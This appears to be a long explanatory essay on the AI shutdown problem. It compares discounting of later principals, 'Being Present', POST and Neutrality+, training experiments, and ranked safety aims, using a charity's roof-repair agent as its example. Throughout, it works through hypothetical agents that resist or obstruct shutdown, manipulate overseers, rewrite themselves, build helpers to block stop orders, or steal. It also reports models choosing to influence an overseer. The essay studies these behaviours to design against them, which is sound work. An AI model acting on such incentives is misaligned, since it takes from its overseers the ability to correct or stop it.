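The agent's notes would let April's director get 24 of his 30, or four-fifths. With notes that good, a fairly mild discount on later principals is enough for the agent to accept shutdown. But the designers can't rely on this, because the threshold depends on how useful the agent believes it is. An agent that overrates itself will refuse shutdown at discount factors the designers thought were safe.

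Discounting also weakens the motive to manipulate. In Bob's case, suppose doing nothing is worth 0 at every step and there is no last step. Influencing him is worth -100 now and 100 at each later step, so the agent gains from it only if its discount factor is above one half. As in the shutdown example, the agent wrongs one time slice to please the rest. But an agent with a factor of 0.52 would accept the stop order and still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues treat the length of time over which an AI optimises as a useful but imperfect control, because shortening it can create new incentives to influence people.

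### What patience costs

So far the discount has applied to principals, but a designer could instead discount outcomes, so that the agent cares less about results that arrive later. An agent can give April's director no weight and still care about April's roofs, because March's director cares about them. If the agent instead multiplies the value of an outcome by 0.53 for each day of delay, it will care little about April's roofs whichever director is asking. Suppose it orders tiles on Monday and the roofers fit them on Friday. The benefit then counts for about 8% of its full value, so the agent won't place the order unless that benefit is at least 13 times the cost.

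In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that agents patient enough to be useful will sometimes interfere with their shutdown button, even though doing so uses up time and energy.

His argument starts with an agent that will give up some progress now for a sufficiently larger gain later, and won't make the opposite trade on bad enough terms. This agent may be shut down before the later gain arrives. If it prefers carrying on to being shut down, even without the extra gain, then it also prefers giving up some progress now, carrying on and collecting the gain to being shut down. It will therefore give up some progress to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers to be shut down, the reverse argument shows that it will give up progress to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, it will do either in the right circumstances. A more patient agent needs a smaller later gain to justify a given sacrifice,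 so it will sacrifice more.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It should at least prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, or it would hardly be useful. Suppose it is also indifferent to an extra step in which it finds nothing before shutting down. Then it prefers finding nothing at first and 101 facts later to finding 50 facts and being shut down, so it will give up all 50 facts to avoid shutdown.

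An agent with a constant discount factor gives up 50 facts now for 101 later whenever the factor is above 50/101, or about 0.495. A factor of 0.53 was low enough for obedience in the slice example, but it is too high here. The 101 later facts are worth about 53.5 to the agent now, so it avoids the shutdown.

Designers could train a less patient agent by rewarding early results more than late ones. Thornley considers this promising, but he says any amount of impatience makes the agent either less useful or less safe to shut down than people would like. Each action also starts a new step in his setup, so steps are short, and an agent that cared only about the next one would seem to people to be flailing. For impatience to work, tampering with the button must actually require the agent to give up more than it is willing to. The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or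 judge them equally good, and Thornley is exploring agents that have no preference between shorter and longer running times.

Discounting later principals avoids some of this drawback, since the agent can still work towards distant results that the present principal wants. But whether the agent obeys then depends on the size of the discount factor. In the basic example, it obeys with a factor of 0.5 but not with 0.6, and nobody would know in advance whether a real agent's factor was low enough to make it obey.

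### Weight on the present alone

Harms preferred to put as much weight as possible on the present, an approach he calls "Being Present". He first had to explain what "the present" means for a policy, since a policy covers what the agent does at every time.

Harms splits the policy into separate rules, one for each of the agent's actions, and requires all the rules to be the same. The agent can still behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday, but only if it observes something different, such as a new clock reading or a record of Monday's work. He considers this realistic because a machine must work out the date from what it observes.

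The agent therefore assigns each time step a probability of being the present one. Harms weights the time slices by these probabilities instead of equally. An agent that is 95% sure it is in March gives March's director 95% of the weight. If she orders a shutdown, obeying scores 0.95 and refusing can score at most 0.05. Once the agent is certain of the time, it acts only on the present principal's values, as expressed in her present action.

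Harms suspected that this might be too extreme and suggested adjustments. Spreading a little weight to nearby steps might lead the agent to check with its principal before acting, though he called this wishful thinking. The slice example suggests that some spreading is compatible with obedience, since the agent still obeyed when the present had about half the weight. Alternatively, the agent could empower only the present principal while avoiding manipulation of past and future ones. This would protect Bob's later selves without giving them a say in the agent's decisions.

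Harms also proposed changing the baseline from an agent that never acts to one that is inactive only for the present moment. The original baseline rewarded brainwashing that copied what a replacement agent would have done.

He later illustrated this with a machine that has a tiny chance of freezing each minute. Its principal's values after a one-minute freeze would be almost exactly her present values, so the comparison no longer depends on imagined replacements. If she asked, such an agent could also build her a fortress to keep out people who wanted to manipulate her. Over many years, the agent's work might leave her values far from what they would otherwise have been, but no single minute of it would have changed them much.

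None of these changes fixes the subtraction error in Harms's measure of power. The treacherous servants could serve Alice gruel on a single evening, even when there is no later Alice to consider. "Being Present" therefore answers the question of whose orders count, but it still needs a sound account of what it means to serve that principal.

### Would it serve today's principal for ever?

A reader raised an objection with Harms. In March the agent cares only about March's director, and it can foresee that in April it will care only about April's. Agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their own goals, so this one might rewrite itself in March to keep serving March's director forever. An agent that didn't care about the future at all might be worse at long-range planning, and the reader thought even that agent might rewrite itself.

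Harms replied that this isn't how a corrigible agent behaves. If the agent thought its principal didn't know about the coming change, it would tell her that tomorrow it would answer to tomorrow's principal, and ask whether she wanted to fix that. If she already knew, it would leave its design alone, because she could change it whenever she liked.

He also thought the mathematics supported him. An agent that cares about one time step treats everything later, including its own future behaviour, as part of the world that its principal may have wishes about. It will rewrite itself if her action shows that she wants it to serve her above her later selves, but not if her action shows that she wants it to respond to them.

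The difficult case is when a principal gives an order without saying whether successors may cancel it. Suppose the director says only "repair the ten roofs". Harms's measure considers all the possible people who might give that order. If 95% of them want their successors to be free to cancel the work, they would each lose 20 if the agent made itself impossible to redirect. The other 5% want the roofs repaired whatever else happens, and would each gain 20. Rewriting itself to prevent redirection is then worth −18 on average, so the agent doesn't do it. If the percentages were reversed, it would. Harms accepted that there is a problem if almost everyone who would say "make paperclips" values nothing else.

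His fixed prior may make this worse. It favours simple values, and wanting only ten roofs is simpler than wanting ten roofs and a say for one's successor. The agent could therefore mistake an ordinary order for a fanatic's. A designer could reduce the risk by having the principal state, as a standing part of her orders, that she wants the agent to answer to whoever comes next.

The agent could also bind April's director without rewriting itself, by spending March signing contracts that nobody can cancel, so that the roofs get finished whatever he wants. Here too, the agent's behaviour depends on what it thinks March's director wants. Giving a small weight to nearby principals would help, because the agent would then have a reason of its own to avoid limiting their choices.

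The reader accepted Harms's reply about a single time step but still doubted that developers could train a competitive AI with only short-term aims. Part of this doubt comes from confusing principals with outcomes. If March's director wants the roofs to last thirty years, the agent has a reason to choose tiles that last thirty years. But her plans will take many steps, and at each one the agent will serve whoever is then in charge. It can start a ten-year programme but can't guarantee the second year. A charity with human staff has the same limitation, and most people would think it reasonable to accept this so that the charity can change course.

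No one knows whether a trained system would plan far ahead while staying loyal only to its present principal. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed his proposal for corrigible agents.

### What the present principal wants for later ones

An agent that gives later principals no weight of its own can still do a lot for them if the present principal asks it to. March's director may care about her successor, and she can order the agent to stop, transfer the £110,000 to the treasurer, leave good notes and keep a copy of itself for April. The agent then protects April's director because March's director asked it to, and it stops protecting him if she withdraws the request.

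This doesn't help Alice, who wanted her assistant to resist her. Her latest request is for fast food, so the assistant orders it. If she wants a firmer commitment, she has to place it outside the assistant's judgement, for example by giving a friend joint control of her food budget. The charity's trustees could likewise require two signatures before anyone deletes the agent. The agent would still obey whoever has the authority to give the order, but changing who has that authority would protect later principals from a careless or spiteful director.

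A present principal may also have wishes about her own future self. Harms gives the example of wanting on Monday to be someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, while not trusting an AI to rearrange his neurons. An agent that tried to satisfy Monday's wish might manipulate him into exercising. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should follow his instructions and not act on the wish, even if his mistrust is unjustified. The agent should therefore weigh later principals according to what the present one asks for, not its guess about what she would like them to become.

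Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has instead proposed agents that serve their users' *short-term preferences*, which include a preference for being able to correct the agent. These are preferences about the near future that reflect a person's longer aims, not just small, immediate requests. His examples include remaining in control of a company and its profits, and acquiring "flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". A user with such preferences wants to keep options open for later, so the agent may gather and save resources without giving later users separate weight.

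Christiano also means the preferences people would have on reflection, which may differ from those they express. Suppose March's director orders the agent to stop but would, if she thought for longer, care as much about April's option as April's director will. Refusing is then worth 15 − 10 = 5 by her own reflective standards, so an agent serving those standards has the same reason to disobey as one that gives April's director equal weight.

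The researcher Wei Dai argued that if the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that a user would on reflection prefer it to keep running, it will resist her physical attempt to switch it off and so fail the 2015 definition of corrigibility. Wei Dai also suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences when arguing that the agent would be safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete with other AIs.

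Christiano replied that he had meant reflective preferences throughout. He argued that ideas such as "remaining in control" make little sense without them, because a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control. He expected the AI to be well calibrated and to understand people well enough that, on average, it would be right when it decided not to be corrigible. But he allowed that people may want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection. If they did, the agent would stop when March's director told it to, even if it predicted she would change her mind after another hour's thought.

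## Can an agent be made neutral about when it is stopped?

The proposals so far try to settle the conflict by deciding whose wishes count. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, leaves the agent free to care about anyone and instead changes its attitude to its own running time. He proposes training agents that care how well a run goes but have no preference between a run that ends early and one that ends late. The charity's agent could then care a great deal about April's director and still do nothing to keep itself running to serve him.

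### A gap between short runs and long ones

A *trajectory* is one possible run of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

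A POST-agent may prefer ending in April with ten finished roofs to ending in April with seven, but it has no preference between either of these and ending in March with four. No single scale of value can represent this, because four roofs in March would have to score the same as both seven and ten in April. Economists call such preferences incomplete, and Thornley argues that they are quite ordinary. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley would choose pistachio over mint with raisins, however, whereas no change, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer one length to another.

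An agent that was merely indifferent about when it is stopped would lose its neutrality much more easily. If it valued four roofs in March exactly as much as seven in April, the prospect of an eighth roof in April would give it a reason to stay on, and the prospect of only six would give it a reason to get itself shut down. Thornley's patience theorem, which implies that useful agents sometimes interfere with their shutdown button, applies only to agents without gaps in their preferences.

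Some philosophers argue that a trader could exploit these gaps in the agent's preferences by offering it a series of swaps until it had paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. His critics consider it irrational to let past choices bind present ones, but his proposal only requires that developers can build an agent that does so.

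### Why the agent wouldn't toss a coin over a stop order

It would be alarming if an agent ordered to stop in March chose at random between March and April. Thornley replies that a capable agent is never certain when it will stop. If it accepts the order, the director may still relent, and if it obstructs her, she may still find another way to switch it off. Each option therefore carries some chance of stopping in March and some chance of stopping in April, and an agent can prefer one such gamble to the other without violating POST.

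Thornley derives the preference he wants from a principle about pointless payments. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lengths of time before shutdown won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*. The agent chooses X over Y whenever both give some chance to the same lengths, X is at least as good as Y given each length, and X is better given at least one.

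In the charity example, continuing past the March shutdown order loses 10 in March and gains an average of 15 in April, for a net gain of 5. Suppose the agent can obstruct the order, which loses 1 but raises its chance of reaching April from 5% to 95%.

| Choice | Value if it stops in March | Value if it runs to April | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the order | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Obstruct the order | −1 | 4 | 3.75 |

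An agent that maximises the average obstructs shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two choices at each length, finds that accepting is better by 1 in both cases, and accepts. The benefit to April's director makes no difference because it is in both April figures. If that benefit were a thousand times larger, or fifty more directors were waiting, both figures would rise by the same amount. Under equal weighting, enough later principals could outweigh the present one. They can't do so with a neutral agent, even though it still values serving each of them just as much.

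This requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at one run length and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting uses time and energy the agent could have put into its work. The condition fails if the agent values resistance for its own sake, so he rules out such preferences.

That exclusion is more demanding when the agent has had several principals. Suppose February's director told it to carry on until all ten roofs were finished, whatever anyone said later, and it had been trained to value carrying out every order it had ever received. Obstructing March's order to stop might then make the run better by the agent's values, however long the run lasted, and neutrality would not prevent the obstruction. Designers would have to train the agent to treat orders like February's as cancelled when a later principal tells it to stop.

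### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when an option is better if the agent stops at one time and worse if it stops at another, as is usual for anyone who saves or invests. Suppose the charity's agent holds a reserve that only it can use. The reserve yields 10 if the agent uses it at step 1, or 25 if the agent keeps it until step 2, and the agent will stop after one of these steps.

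| Choice | Value if it stops after step 1 | Value if it stops after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the reserve at step 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep it for step 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, for such cases. When two options give some chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ *u*ᵢ(Yᵢ).

Here Xᵢ is what option X offers if the run has length *i*, *u*ᵢ is how much the agent values it, and each sum covers all possible lengths. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability that the option leads to a run of that length. Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out, so the agent keeps the reserve.

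The sum makes sense only if the values of runs of different lengths share a scale. POST doesn't supply one, so designers have to create it through training. They could train the agent to be indifferent between two gambles, each with an equal chance of a short run and a long run. The first gamble adds a pound only if the run is short, and the second adds a pound only if it is long. The agent would then be indifferent to moving equal amounts of value from one length to the other.

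The reserve example illustrates the proof. If the agent keeps the reserve, it gets 0 after a short run and 25 after a long one. By Neutrality, that is better than getting 0 after a short run and 24 after a long one. The agent is indifferent between this second option and one that gives 12 at each length, because the only difference is that 12 has moved from the long run to the short one. Getting 12 at each length is better than the 10 at each length that the agent gets by using the reserve now. So if its preferences are transitive, it must prefer to keep the reserve.

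Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save and invest, but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive. The agent doesn't need that false belief to behave the same way. It can know how to prolong its run and still not do so.

### What present and later principals lose

Now suppose that a stop after step 1 is 95% likely. On average, using the reserve yields 10 and keeping it yields 0.05 × 25, or 1.25. The agent still keeps it, because it doesn't take the probability of a stop into account. The present principal loses 10, and 95% of the time no later principal gains anything. The loss would be much smaller if the treasurer could take over the reserve.

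Designers can change this by choosing a different scale. Thornley points out that they can make a pound after a short run count for half as much as a pound after a long one, or any other fraction, so that the agent acts as if it believed whatever fixed probabilities they choose. If the longer run gets a share *w* of the weight, keeping the reserve scores 25*w* and using it scores 10. The agent keeps the reserve when *w* is above 40%, and uses it if *w* matches the true probability of 5%.

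But the designers fix these weights in training, and the true odds of shutdown change with new information. In an ordinary month the director is unlikely to stop the agent, so the designers might reasonably put 95% of the weight on the longer run. If she then gives notice that she will probably stop it tomorrow, the agent keeps saving. Adjustable weights reduce but don't remove the kind of fault Thornley criticises in two older proposals, whose agents behave as if no shutdown will ever come and so invest even when they are very unlikely to see the return.

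Later principals can lose as well. Suppose it costs the agent 2 to write handover notes, which are worth 12 to April's director if it has gone by then and nothing if it is still running. With a share *s* of the weight on an early stop, the notes score

12*s* − 2.

With half the weight on an early stop, writing the notes scores 4, and the agent writes them because a stop in March with good notes is better than one without them. With only 5% of the weight on an early stop, writing them scores −1.4, so the agent doesn't. It still doesn't if the stop has become 95% likely, although the notes would then be worth 9.4 on average. The director can get around this by asking for notes, as long as the agent has learned to value following her instructions however long it runs.

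A neutral agent also takes no care to avoid being stopped. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can add $1 to its user's bank account by honest work or $2 by theft. Theft makes an immediate shutdown 99% likely, and work makes it 1% likely. If the agent survives, it earns another $100 either way. Work therefore yields $100 on average and theft $3. But theft yields a dollar more than work both when the agent is shut down immediately and when it survives, so a neutral agent steals. Most of the loss falls on whoever would have received the later $100.

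Thornley accepts that this is a drawback. He replies that people can still stop the agent, retrain it to care about the law, and repeat this until it behaves well. That works if they notice the theft and the first mistake isn't too damaging.

Neutrality leaves later principals some protection against accidents. Shutdown can mean receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car need not count as being shut down earlier. Thornley imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that will receive the signal at step 5. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of doing four units of work or none, which averages two. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses one step but is certain to do three units, so it waits. The charity's agent could likewise pay for a backup in case the office floods, but it wouldn't pay for one to survive the director's shutdown order.

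### When a neutral agent might still resist

Thornley discusses several exceptions. In one, an agent that cares only about paperclips might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. The agent would have no interest in protecting the button's position, so several independent buttons should be enough.

The agent may also treat the length of its run as evidence of how powerful it is. In one example, accepting shutdown yields 1 paperclip after a short run and 3 after a long one. Resisting yields 0 after a short run but 10 after a long one, because an agent that resists and survives has learned that it is powerful. If short and long runs are weighted equally, Neutrality+ favours resistance, since the totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for accepting.

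Thornley expects such cases to be uncommon. Surviving after accepting an order is also good news, since it suggests that people approve of the agent's work. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even stronger evidence of the agent's power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent would choose the feeble attempt, which would almost certainly fail.

The most troubling exception for later principals arises when the agent decides in advance the circumstances in which it will survive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that April's work will be worth nothing, in which case the director will let the agent run. Otherwise the work will be worth 3, but she will probably stop the agent first, leaving only a 10% chance overall that it does the valuable work. The agent could build a helper now that would raise this chance to 40% by blocking her. Across the cases where the agent reaches April,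 the average value of its work that month would rise from 0.5 to 1.33, while the value of a March stop would stay the same. The agent therefore builds the helper if doing so uses no resources.

The agent would then protect itself in exactly the cases where April's director had the most to gain. Thornley's main answer is that the agent loses something by making such arrangements. In this example, with equal weights, any loss above about 0.42 deters the agent, because it bears that loss whether it stops in March or April. He adds that the arrangements with the smallest losses will usually be easy for people to spot. Once the news has arrived, the agent has no reason to resist unless it can do so without loss, so the danger depends on whether it can commit itself or another machine beforehand.

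### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend experiments that Thornley and others published in 2025. The earlier team used a basic algorithm to train simple agents on a single gridworld. They also proved that any agent that maximized reward under their scheme would get the highest possible scores for usefulness and neutrality. They didn't test whether the scheme worked for neural networks or on gridworlds the agent hadn't seen.

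Both teams had the agent play the same board many times without remembering earlier rounds. It collects coins before shutdown and can press a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first round's length in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent without a memory can't take turns between the lengths, so it does best by choosing at random. Dividing by *m* cancels the advantage of longer runs that offer more coins.

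In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported training neural networks with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 boards of up to five squares by five. They then tested the agents on 200 boards with new designs. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the choice and tested it on 1,000 more. They compared these with default agents, which simply earned the value of each coin.

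*Usefulness* measures the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. *Neutrality*, as a score, measures how random its choice of length is:

neutrality = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that it chooses length *i*. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

| Agent | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
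|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, default reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model, new reward | 1.000 | 0.966 |

A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time. Cullen and colleagues say this is random enough, because the argument for accepting shutdown doesn't need an even split. They were surprised that the new reward made the gridworld agents more useful on unfamiliar boards. On the training boards, the default PPO agents did better, 0.947 to 0.886. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice keeps agents from overfitting to the training boards.

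These scores show that the training makes agents choose at random, which isn't yet obedience. An agent with a perfect score presses the delay button half the time when it is sure what the button does. It becomes safe only if it stops giving anything up to change how long it runs once outcomes are uncertain. Cullen and colleagues plan to test Neutrality+ itself but haven't yet.

One small test of resistance gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut them down. In the sample prompt, leaving the overseer alone brings 21 coins if shutdown comes early and 46 if it comes late, for an average of 23.5. Influencing the overseer brings 8 coins if shutdown comes early and 30 if it comes late, but it makes late shutdown much more likely, so the average is 24.5.

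The default models chose influence 91% of the time and the newly trained models 47%. That is a large reduction, but a neutral agent would never choose influence in the sample prompt, because it brings fewer coins at both lengths. A rate of 47% is also close to that of a model that had only learned to answer two-way questions at random.

The experiments also had no later principals, and nobody ordered the agents to stop. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their boards are simple. One of the main reasons for trying POST is that developers might be able to instil it more reliably than they can align an agent with human preferences, but Cullen and colleagues leave open whether they can.

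### Is neutrality necessary, and what does it cost?

Thorstad doubts that agents need to be made neutral about when they are stopped. His dog drops its food when asked, and he describes it as having an *unconditional* preference for eating the food and a *conditional* preference for dropping it. Thornley had earlier proved a theorem that an agent will interfere with its shutdown button whenever it prefers what would happen if nobody pressed the button. He assumed that the agent cares only about what happens next, and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

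Thorstad adds an earlier stage to the model, in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. An agent that learns from the request, or cares about respecting it, may then not interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley has argued that developers may fail to train agents to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still be unwilling to ignore urgent warnings of catastrophe.

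Thornley's 2025 paper defends POST as a backup for when better methods fail. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as resistance, while avoiding it by pleasing her does not. But the length of a run is easy to observe, so developers can reward the right behaviour accurately. Thorstad wants to know how likely agents are to resist before anyone gives up performance to prevent it. Some tested models kept working after being told they would be shut down, though by his account clearer instructions largely removed this. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found low but nonzero average rates of resistance across seven current models in *ShutdownMod*.

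However, conditional preferences don't settle the conflict over later principals. A large enough gain to April's director could still outweigh the agent's respect for the March order, whereas neutrality doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

Thorstad also objects that neutrality limits what an agent achieves. He compares a useful and neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. Such a person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each possible length of its run but ignores its power to choose a longer run, in which it could often do more.

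Suppose the best short run collects a coin worth 2 and the best long run a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 4 every time, while an agent that chooses evenly between the lengths averages 3. If the second coin is worth 400, the ordinary agent collects 400 and the other averages 201. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, yet both agents receive the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". They chose it because an agent that maximised total coins would always take the longer run, and so violate POST.

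Thornley had anticipated the comparison with the tax dodger. The dodger reasons badly because he prefers paying his taxes and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the agent's neutrality could still leave its users worse off, since they may well prefer the long run.

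He also argues that the agent would choose at random mainly during training. When outcomes are uncertain, it follows Neutrality+ and can make long-term investments. For example, it will give up $1 now for $3 at the next step if the two possible run lengths have equal weight. This removes much of the loss from random choice, but the agent still won't give up anything to make a longer run more likely, however valuable that run would be.

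How much this matters depends on who else can prolong the run. On Cullen and colleagues' boards, only the agent can press the delay button, so whatever it forgoes is lost. At the charity, the director can keep the agent running whenever she thinks the work is worth it. She loses out from the agent's neutrality mainly when she doesn't know what a longer run would achieve, and the agent can reduce that loss by telling her. April's director has no such control in March, so he depends on her to keep the agent running or leave him a way to restart it.

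## Should a stop command outrank every other aim?

A neutral agent accepts a stop order because it has no preference about how long it runs. Designers could instead let the agent want to keep running to serve April's director or anyone else, but rank obedience to a stop order above all its other aims. Under this kind of ranking, called *strict priority*, no gain on a lower aim can make up for any loss on a higher one. The agent compares its options on the top aim first and considers the next aim only to break ties.

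At the charity, stopping in March satisfies the top aim and refusing doesn't, which settles the comparison. The result would be the same if April's director stood to gain 15 million from a refusal instead of 15.

Benavoli and colleagues show that giving obedience a large bonus is not the same as ranking it above every other aim. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for obeying and 15 for each later principal it serves, and loses 10 in March for refusing. Refusing is then worth 95 with seven later principals and 110 with eight, so with eight the agent refuses. A bigger bonus only raises the number of principals needed. With an infinite bonus, every way of carrying on would be worth infinity when nobody has ordered a stop, so the agent would have no reason to prefer finishing ten roofs to finishing seven. Benavoli and colleagues therefore score obedience and the task separately, and compare task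 scores only when the obedience scores are equal.

The first score depends on what the principal has said. After "stop", being off scores 1 and running scores 0. After "carry on", the scores are reversed, so the agent has no reason to shut itself down unasked. But the agent can score 1 in either situation by obeying, and its second score is higher when no stop order arrives, because the roofs get finished. The agent may therefore try to keep the director from giving the order. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave time out of their model, and that an agent might accept a loss now to be able to manipulate the button later.

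### Five aims in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, closes this gap by ranking several safety aims above the task:

1. Deference: the agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points if its action changes the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
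3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses points for changing a set of side measures, in a version of attainable utility preservation adapted to an agent that can't observe everything.
5. Task reward, which has an upper limit.

Preserving resources falls under one of the existing aims. The £110,000 can count in fourth place, if the designers include the charity's ability to pay roofers among the side measures, or in fifth, as part of the task, but either way it ranks below deference. The agent can look after resources by proposing to spend a day covering the two open roofs. If the director responds by switching it off, it shuts down, even though the roofs will get wet.

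In the 2025 version, "doing nothing" meant that the world stayed exactly as it was. In the revised version that Nayebi presented in January 2026, the weather keeps changing and people keep acting while the agent does nothing. Under this definition, as with the side-effect penalties discussed earlier, the agent loses nothing by accepting a shutdown that was coming anyway.

Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single round always waits for the human, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and only then pursues the task. Unlike the off-switch results, this result holds even if the human makes mistakes or knows different things from the agent. But Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can still leave people worse off, and adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to rule that out.

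### The guarantee over several rounds

A one-round game has no later principals, so the longer version matters more here. It lasts a fixed number of rounds, shutdown is permanent, and any agents the first one creates inherit its five aims. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The agent's scores may be slightly wrong and its plans slightly imperfect. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or has more impact than it should.

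The proof rests on a demanding condition. Nayebi builds the ranking from a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart for the higher aims to win. This works in one round because the lower scores are limited. Over many rounds they add up, like the later principals who outweighed the bonus of 100. The theorem therefore requires each safety margin, which is roughly how far a higher aim outweighs the aims below it, to exceed the most that later rounds could be worth:

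margin > 2 × *B*ₘₐₓ × γ/(1 − γ),

where *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest total score possible in one round. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, the weight on low impact. *B*ₘₐₓ is larger than 4α₄, because it includes four weights of at least that size. The condition can therefore hold only if

α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be below one ninth. Nayebi's 2025 version suggested widening the gaps between the weights for agents with discount factors near 1. That can't meet this condition, because larger weights at the top also make *B*ₘₐₓ larger.

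With a factor of one ninth, the next round counts for 11% as much as this one, and the round after that for about 1%. The agent in the ten-slice example obeyed with a factor of 0.53 and no ranking. So where the theorem applies, the agent cares so little about later rounds that it would have little reason to disobey for the sake of later principals. A more patient agent with the same five aims might still obey, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

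The guarantee also weakens fast as rounds are added. The limit on the chance of failure is proportional to

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T* − 1),

where *T* is the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1 and ten rounds, this comes to about 1.1 billion. Unless the agent's errors are smaller than about a billionth of its safety margins, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. Nayebi's 2026 version describes the results as a guide to what developers should estimate, and says they are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

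### Can these aims give the agent a reason to stay on?

Under Nayebi's definition, the aim of keeping the switch working doesn't conflict with a stop command, even though a stopped agent can't offer April's director a switch to press. A switch counts as working if pressing it leaves the agent off, and an agent that is already off passes that test. The best possible score is 0, for changing nothing, so the agent can't score higher by providing extra switches or finding more people to press them.

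The same formula penalises improvements as well as damage. If the switch is broken, an agent that mends it scores lower than one that leaves it broken for April's director. Under the 2015 definition of corrigibility, the agent should tend to mend it.

Deference is the more serious problem. The agent earns +1 in every round in which it asks and waits, whereas an agent that is off apparently earns 0, the score for anything other than the listed moves. Suppose March's director will certainly switch the agent off if it asks her this round, while later principals would let it run. Asking is worth 1 and then nothing. Acting without asking costs 1 now but lets the agent ask, and earn 1, in every later round. With no last round, and leaving the other aims aside, acting is worth

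−1 + γ/(1 − γ),

which is more than 1 when γ is above two-thirds. The agent would then override one director so that it could defer to many others.

Nayebi's condition on γ excludes this case, but the ranking by itself doesn't. Strict priority stops the agent from trading obedience for finished roofs, but it still lets the agent disobey March's director in order to obey her successors, because obeying any of them serves the same aim. Designers who want strict priority to settle the later-principal problem have to make the top aim obedience to the order the agent has just received, rather than total obedience over its lifetime.

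### Very small chances of disobedience

An agent with a strict ranking of aims considers a lower aim only when its options tie on the higher ones, and under uncertainty they hardly ever tie exactly. Suppose its top aim is to have the best possible chance of receiving and obeying any stop order. A second phone line might improve that chance by one in a billion, and a third might improve it a little further. The agent would therefore spend the £110,000 on phone lines and none of it on mending roofs.

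Benavoli and colleagues raise a similar problem with ranking "do not kill" above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with that ranking might refuse to drive to get coffee. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. This makes obedience easier to define, but it doesn't settle when the agent should stop buying phone lines.

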